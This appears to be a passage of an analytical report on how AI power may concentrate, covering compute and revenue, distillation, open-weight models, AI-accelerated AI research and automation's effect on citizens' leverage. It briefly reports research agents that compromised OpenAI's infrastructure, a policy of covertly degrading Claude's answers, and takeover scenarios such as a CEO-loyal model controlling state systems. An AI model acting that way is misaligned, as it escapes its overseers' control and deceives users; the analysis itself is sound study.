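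Shortages favour whoever can pay most. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the fast memory beside an AI processor made up 63% of the cost of the chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. In spring 2026 even the leading companies rationed their products. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic metered use during busy weekday hours.

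A developer that falls behind can profit from the compute shortage by renting out its data centres. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models, and part of a second one. The deal moved compute from a weaker developer to a stronger one without a merger.

### Customers and revenue

Customers help a developer improve its models. Their requests show where a model fails and what people want from it, and the developer can turn some of that into training data. Their payments also fund more compute, which the developer can use to train a better model and attract more customers.

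This loop hasn't kept the early leader ahead. OpenAI had more than five times Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2025, but by mid-2026 Anthropic had overtaken it, largely thanks to tools that write software. If learning from users were decisive, the company with the most users would have been very hard to catch.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that this is why news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) as $70 billion in September 2026 and $50 billion in October.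 The larger figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method. Anthropic's figure was $81 billion at the end of October, so its lead is fairly small when both companies' sales are counted the same way.

Other companies are well behind OpenAI and Anthropic. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion in annualised revenue for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026, and conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the frontier market. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two.

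A large share of revenue doesn't prove that a company can raise prices at will. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient firms can win a large share by being better. The number of competitors also depends on how the market is defined. A business that needs the best available programming agent has two or three suppliers, while one that wants to sort its email has dozens.

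OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is also still small, at about 0.1% of world output. That is far below the 1% threshold for profit in the previous section, and their profits are smaller still. Anthropic's profits are hard to judge because its reported operating profit for the second quarter left out the cost of paying staff in shares.

### Imitation and distillation

*AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economics of AI, describes AI as rewarding scale and early entry but also lowering barriers to entry. Imitation lowers them most directly. If OpenAI used nine-tenths of its research compute to find out what works, a rival that learns the answer can skip much of that work. Ideas spread through published papers and rumours, and sometimes a rival only needs to know that something is possible.

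A developer can also copy a model's behaviour without seeing its weights. It sends a stronger model a huge number of requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This method, called distillation, needs much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own large models, but they object when competitors use it on them. Anthropic, for example, has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

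It is hard to tell how much followers save by borrowing discoveries. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that does this should run fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share of 23% fits this, but Z.ai's 12% is close to OpenAI's 10%. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is very uncertain. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

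Leading developers can try to stop distillation, but their customers may object to their methods. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks its real mistake was to assume that the decision was its to make.

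### How far open-weight models lag behind

An open-weight model lets people without a research budget build on research that someone else paid for. How useful this is depends on how good the best open models are. Epoch AI found that they were an average of four months behind the frontier between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

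The measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model released by then and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

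This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher. Even six months may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models that closed developers have built but not released.

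More recent figures each cover a single skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimated in August that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in the same field at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months.

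All of these lags are well under a year, so by the previous section's indicator the means of building AI are still fairly distributed. The measurements don't support the stronger claim in *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) that Chinese open-weight models have matched the best American ones.

### Prices and users

The price of AI at a fixed level of ability has fallen very fast. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given benchmark score. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell about fortyfold a year, and prices for other tasks and scores fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. These are prices per token (a fragment of text), so they don't reflect any increase in the number of tokens a model uses per answer. The data end in early 2025, before the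 2026 rise in chip rents.

Since then, better software and hardware have probably outweighed the higher rents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did almost 1.8 times as much work. Models of a given capability are also getting smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card could match the best models from a year earlier or less.

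The price of the best model does not necessarily fall in the same way. Customers who want the best model pay what the leading developers charge, and a cheaper model of last year's quality is a substitute only if it is good enough for the job.

Falling prices and free versions have helped AI reach more than a billion people. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023, over 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. These figures don't show which app has more users, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once that month. Adding them together would double-count the many people who use both.

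### American companies and Chinese models

The strongest challenge from open-weight models in 2026 came from China, where Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The model came close enough to the leading American models to alarm Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Western companies have also released large open-weight models. In late October, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. The Rundown AI, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap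 AI with open weights*, adds that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Ergo on two coding tests.

American businesses often choose the Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House of Representatives committees published a report on the trend, covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They found that start-ups and large firms were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

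A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines depends on the developer less than a ChatGPT subscriber depends on OpenAI, because the developer doesn't control the company's copy. But Moonshot decided how to train Kimi K3, and it might have built in biases or weaknesses that users don't notice. It will also decide whether the next version is free.

### The July 2026 letter on open weights

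After Kimi K3 came out, there were reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of 25 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon.

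The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They write that competition "keeps the gains of AI broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They accept that nobody can recall a released model and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models carry risks too, because a few providers become single points of failure and outsiders can't detect the models' faults. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, and want targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying.

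Many of the signatories would gain from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. DoorDash, one of the House chairmen's examples, signed too. OpenAI's reasons are less obvious, since open models compete with its products. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the day before the letter appeared that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, but its strongest models remain closed.

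Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. The company has never released an open-weight model, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

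Amodei disagreed with the signatories about safety. They expect open models to make safeguards easier to develop and to help defenders against attackers. He thought it "at least as likely" that open models would do the reverse, and gave the example of biology, where an attack might take far less time to prepare than a defence. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, so that evidence settles the question.

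Amodei also argued that a ban would not address his main worry, an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He prefers ending sales of advanced chips to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Unlike a ban, these measures would leave American companies free to use existing open models.

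The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both oppose a ban and want rules against unlawful distillation. They differ over whether to presume that open release is safe and how much to restrict the developers that supply most of the best open models.

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, thinks both camps avoid the more important question of who owns the technology. He compares the letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter organised by employees of AI companies and published four days later. In it, more than 1,300 people called for the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. Scott argues that following the open-weights letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy, while following *Pacing the Frontier* could make a few companies indispensable to writing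 the rules meant to restrain them.

He is right that neither proposal would change who owns the data centres or the leading developers. But he may underrate how much open weights limit an owner's power, since a company with an alternative can refuse terms it would otherwise have to accept. Konwinski's proposal comes closer to addressing ownership. He wants universities, governments, charities and companies to fund a research commons with frontier-scale compute for independent scientists, though he concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets.

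### What each force spreads

Falling prices mainly spread the use of AI. They also save customers money, which spreads some of the economic benefit, but they don't give customers a share of a developer's profits or a say in what it builds.

Imitation spreads the means of building AI, though only to organisations that already have chips, engineers and a lot of money. It also limits what the leaders can charge for anything a follower can copy. But it has narrowed the gap in income less than the gap in ability. Chinese developers are only months behind in ability, yet the six largest earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of that gap must come from low prices and free downloads, which benefit customers but bring the developers little income.

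Open weights let anyone with suitable hardware run and adapt a finished model without paying to train it. But much of the income from running the model goes to whoever owns the hardware, and five companies own 71% of that hardware. If open models replaced closed ones everywhere, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a lot of revenue, but Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia might not.

Open weights also let more organizations make some of the decisions about AI. A hospital that runs its own model can choose what the model refuses and when to replace it, and a government that has one is less exposed if a foreign supplier cuts it off. But neither has a say in how the next frontier model is trained or who may use it. An open model also protects them only while a model several months old is nearly as good as the newest one, which might stop being true if AI begins to speed up its own development.

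## How AI that does AI research could widen a small lead

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research would rapidly increase AI capability, and a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now. One company might then pull away from its competitors even if none of them slowed down.

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. She says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI enormously sped up AI research, each month would contain much more progress, so the same lead in months would become a much larger lead in ability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers would soon have a vastly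 more powerful system than any competitor, though she says this depends heavily on how fast the takeoff is.

The gap matters because people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If one company's system, such as Claude, were far ahead of the others, no rival system could keep it in check, and people might have to rely on that same system to protect them from it.

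### From months to multiples

If AI ability, on some measure, doubles every T months, a leader that is L months ahead has gone through L/T more doublings than its follower. Its model is therefore 2^(L/T) times as able.

| Time for ability to double (T) | Gap with a three-month lead | Gap with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times | 64 times |
| Two weeks (half a month) | 64 times | 4,096 times |

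The formula assumes that the follower makes the same progress as the leader L months later, including the same speed-up. If the follower can't reproduce whatever made the leader faster, the lead in months grows too, and the formula understates the gap. The formula also assumes that T stays constant over the length of the lead. If progress slows, a huge gap might be brief. For example, if ability had been doubling every two weeks, a three-month lead would mean a 64-fold gap. If progress then slowed to one doubling every six months, that gap would shrink to 1.4-fold within three months, as the follower finished its own fast period.

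"Doubling of ability" is also imprecise, because ability has no natural unit. It could be measured by the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At those rates, a company with a three-month lead used to have a model that could complete tasks 1.3 times as long as its rival's model could, and now the figure is 1.7. But a model that can handle 20-hour tasks isn't 1.7 times as useful as one that can handle 12-hour tasks, since it may be indispensable for an 18-hour job and no better at writing an email.

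The very large numbers in the table come partly from the choice of scale, and scores on other scales don't keep doubling. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score from the previous section, Epoch AI finds that the best public models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, in a nearly straight line. At that rate, a three-month lead is 3.5 points, and doubling the pace of progress would make it 7 points.

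Converting a lead into months of progress at the old pace is safer. If research runs k times as fast as before, a lead of L months equals kL months at the old pace. This still assumes that someone can measure the pace, but it doesn't require defining "eight times as able".

### Whether the loop has begun

OpenAI's staff give research tasks to agents, AI systems that carry out a task by writing and running code. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 these agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

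OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes how the company estimated success. An AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the success rate if those tasks were mostly failures. Longer tasks still needed a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced.

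A success rate of 46% doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 54% as long, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller because people have to check the agents' work and redo the failures, or larger because agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

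Anthropic's figures have similar problems. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR considers what happens when other work is a strict bottleneck, though not all his colleagues agree with his analysis. If engineers spent half their time on work they could neither skip nor speed up, instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise in code suggests that much of it is work engineers would previously have skipped, such as exploratory tools and long-delayed repairs, and is worth less on average.

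Claude is weaker at choosing what to work on, though it is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because the test only included moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In another experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, two human researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and Claude agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

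These figures all describe parts of the research process. METR tried to measure the overall pace by sending staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed an internal version of the Epoch index that included unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

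Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check that number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

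The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in pace. The internal models make that much less plausible. Benchmarks may also become less helpful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that AI R&D capabilities are getting harder to measure.

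AI has probably begun to speed up its own development, but so far this has made leads only somewhat more valuable. A three-month lead is worth nearly six months of progress at the old pace by METR's central estimate, and about four months by the lower estimate that includes all developers.

### Why doubling the pace takes so much labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra treats a model's ability as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If training compute grows at rate c and the gains from methods grow at rate s, effective compute grows at c + s. To double that growth rate while c stays the same, methods must improve at 2(c + s) − c, or 2s + c. If c and s were equal before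 the doubling, methods must now improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates two and a half to three times, then widens the range to two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product (a simple Cobb-Douglas function). With the same compute, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers as much as making them ten times faster would.

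Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Such reports are weak support, though. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The same square root limits how far a leader can pull away. If better models gave one company four times a rival's research labour, but both had the same compute for experiments, the leader would find improvements only twice as fast. A rival with four times the leader's compute would keep up. Compute is much less unequal than that at the frontier. OpenAI had about one and a half times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025. In this model, that would make OpenAI's research only about a fifth faster if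 both companies put the same share into experiments.

A shortage of compute could also slow the whole industry. Anthropic mentions limited supplies of chips and electricity as possible constraints, along with the chance that scaling up current methods can't produce good research judgement. It considers a stall unlikely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

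### How rivals might stay close

Rivals are speeding up their own research too, so the leader's acceleration alone doesn't increase its lead in months. OpenAI's agents do a growing share of research tasks, and in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As long as every leading developer gets a similar boost, the gap grows only as the formula describes. It could grow further if a leader kept its best research model to itself, which is why Cotra wants companies to sell any model they use internally.

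Ideas also reach rivals through published results and employees who change jobs, but both channels could become less effective during an intelligence explosion. If research moves ten times faster, an idea that takes three months to reach a rival arrives after the equivalent of thirty months of progress at the old pace. Companies also have more reason to keep secrets when their secrets are worth more, as Anthropic's redactions suggest.

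Stealing a model could close the gap much faster. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he argued that China could steal a superintelligent model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that labs should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. A thief with the weights would have almost no lag in ability, but would need enough chips to run the model and continue the research. Theft would keep the race close, but it would not give the public any more say in it.

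A leader might also pause for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one stage of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It later restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models. At the 2024 pace of AI progress, a two-week pause would hardly have mattered. If ability doubled every two weeks, the same pause would set a leader back by a factor of two, so the temptation to skip pauses grows as AI research speeds up.

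### Forecasts of how far the loop will go

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether the loop can keep going without much more compute. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

Erdil described the fast case as a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding ways to make better AI from a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. This feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, and might deliver ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

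Kokotajlo puts the probability of the fast case above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current models' weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once AI is doing the research.

Patel has moved towards the faster forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how fast AI had improved in fields where someone can check the answer. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is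 no slowdown.

METR's findings somewhat support the faster forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a doubling over one year doesn't settle the disagreement, because Erdil doubts whether the feedback will continue through many more doublings. Anthropic was also adding compute throughout, so the assessment didn't test what happens when the number of chips is fixed.

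How much a small lead concentrates power depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. If the pace of research doubles and stays there, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate. If AI delivers ten years of progress in six months, the same lead equals five years of progress at the old rate.

### What a lead would have to become

Even a company with a five-year lead in AI ability would still have to turn that lead into power over others. Cotra describes two ways this could happen. In one, the company sells its model, and the police and armed forces come to depend on it completely. If the company had trained the model to be loyal to its chief executive, the state's own systems would then serve that executive. In the other, the company keeps its best model internal and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

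Selling the model gives the company this kind of power only if officials put it in charge of important systems and fail to discover that it obeys the company. Cotra therefore wants companies to train models to obey the law instead, with internal controls against secret changes and a third party to verify those controls. Developing weapons takes materials, factories and tests. AI could plan these quickly but might not speed up the physical work as much. A cyberattack would need far less equipment, so it is probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI ability into a threat.

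To widen its lead this way, a company would need enough chips to run many copies of its model. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their chips, so the owners could cut off their access, and a government could also intervene. The company would also have limited time to use its lead. If progress slowed after a three-month lead had grown very large, rivals would reach the leader's level about three months later, unless the leader had already found a way to stop them. It might do so by disabling their chips, an endgame Altman called terrible.

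## What happens to citizens' bargaining power when AI replaces labour

Citizens could lose power even if no AI developer pulled far ahead of its rivals. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and employers need people to work. This gives ordinary people leverage, because they can strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. Several writers argue that democracy rests partly on this leverage, and that AI could remove it by doing the work people do now.

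### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and they also benefit from being needed. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever its rulers think of the public. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because every society so far has needed its people.

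In their account, citizens could lose power without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a state that relies on human officials falls behind one that doesn't. People might stay comfortable while deciding less and less, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. AI systems could end up directing most of the economy and government, with no human elite in charge.

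In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect employers to stop hiring juniors once AI can do entry-level work, and then to lay off people at higher and higher levels. They argue that when governments and companies earn their money from AI, spending on schools, salaries or welfare will no longer pay for itself. In their scenario, humans rather than AI systems hold the power, at least for a while, and the winners are AI companies, governments, and owners of land and energy.

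Drago and Laine also give an older example of technology changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine fear that AI will concentrate power and wealth, as bronze did.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a deliberately extreme and unlikely case in which a rich family converts its car factory to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and run its estate. A feudal lord lived off his peasants but also needed them, along with a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, whereas this family has robots to do the work. It no longer sells anything or pays wages, so the government has no transactions to tax and might be unable to afford to support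 everyone else, even if it wanted to.

Carvalho thinks the main danger would remain even if AI were cheap and anyone could run it, because people who already had capital would still stop needing workers. If he is right, falling prices and open-weight models would weaken the AI companies without restoring the leverage of people who live on wages. His first remedy is for competition authorities to prevent companies from accumulating economic control, as American antitrust law originally aimed to do. This would also have a limited effect, because competing firms could all still replace their staff with AI.

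### When an elite concedes

Carvalho draws on a theory that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson published in 2000 to explain why European elites gave poorer people the vote. They argued that elites gave up wealth and power to avoid unrest. In a simplified version, an elite that faces demands for rights compares three costs. C is the cost of conceding, R is the cost of repression, and L is the expected loss from refusing and putting up with the consequences. The elite concedes when

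C < R and C < L, where L = S + pV.

S is the income the elite loses to strikes, p is the probability that a revolt succeeds, and V is what the elite would lose in a successful revolt.

Suppose an elite earns $100 billion a year and would lose all of it in a successful revolt. This figure and the others below are invented.

| Choice | Yearly cost before automation | Yearly cost after automation |
|---|---|---|
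| Concede (C) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Repress (R) | $30 billion | $8 billion |
| Refuse and accept the risk (L) | $25 billion + 10% of $100 billion = $35 billion | $3 billion + 2% of $100 billion = $5 billion |

Before automation, conceding to the public's demands is the elite's cheapest option. After automation, strikes do little damage because machines do most of the work, and surveillance and automated policing make it cheaper to repress the public and defend against revolt. The elite then saves $15 billion a year by refusing the same demands.

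AI could also make concessions cheaper. If it cut the cost of housing, food and medicine so much that the elite could provide the same standard of living for only $4 billion, the elite would concede again, but it would be conceding goods and not necessarily political rights. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote mattered because it made other concessions last. It let citizens defend their gains at the next election, when the crowd had gone home and the elite could otherwise have stopped paying. An elite with little to fear from crowds has little reason to offer that guarantee, so abundance could spread income while the elite keeps control of decisions.

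The inequality treats the elite as one actor, but real elites are usually divided. If two factions compete for office or markets, one may want the public's support, and Carvalho expects that citizens may have to rely on such rivalries.

### The evidence from oil states

States that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest historical test because they get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Michael Ross counts hundreds of studies since 2001 on whether resource wealth harms politics. He concludes there, and in *Politics of the resource curse*, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracies.

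Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the claim that dependence on natural resources favours authoritarian rule. Many earlier studies compared oil states with other states, which may differ for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that when a country came to depend more on resources, its democracy did not tend to weaken, and its transition from authoritarian rule was no less complete.

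Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that in the 1970s, governments of developing countries gained control of oil income that foreign companies had previously taken. This explanation implies that oil does little political harm until the money reaches the government.

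That condition matters for AI, because most of the income from AI now goes to companies, and the leading ones are American. If the United States taxed them heavily enough to replace income tax, its government would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. Most other governments would be more like oil states before then, with foreign firms taking the profits. Carvalho expects them to lose income tax as jobs disappear and to struggle to tax AI companies that can move their profits to tax havens. Their problem would be too little revenue, rather than so much that they no longer depend on their citizens.

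Oil states also vary widely. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt, as the inequality would predict, though Oman's rulers kept control of decisions.

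Norway shared both its oil wealth and political power. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and an elected parliament is in charge. But Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. According to research that Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

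The comparison with oil may understate the threat AI poses to citizens' bargaining power. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, clerks and nurses, and AI might eventually replace them too. The comparison may also overstate the threat to some countries, because the evidence for the resource curse since 1980 concerns whether dictatorships become democracies, and several of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are already democracies.

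### How much labour AI has replaced so far

The argument is about a future in which AI does most work, and the economy in 2026 is far from that. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If that share still holds, American workers earn about $19 trillion a year. In June 2026, the generative AI industry's worldwide revenue was about $175 billion a year, less than 1% of that.

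Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for at least 80% less, so that each dollar spent on it replaces at least five dollars of pay. If every dollar of the AI industry's revenue came from an American employer and replaced five dollars of pay, AI would have displaced less than 5% of US wages. The true figure is probably much lower, because many customers live outside the US or use AI to help with work they still do themselves. This rough calculation can rule out a collapse in labour's share of income caused by purchased AI, but not serious losses in one occupation, such as programming.

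AI can do much more work than it has taken over from people. OpenAI's research agents are used at a company with some of the best models and staff who know how to use them, so their success rate shows what other employers may soon be able to automate, not how many workers those employers have laid off.

Steady employment and pay would not refute the theory either. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, cite a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages rise because people become more productive in the tasks that only they can do, and collapse once too few of those tasks are left. Drago and Laine also expect companies to cut hiring before they cut staff, so a fall in entry-level hiring would be an earlier sign than layoffs. But high interest rates or a weak economy can also cause such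 a fall.

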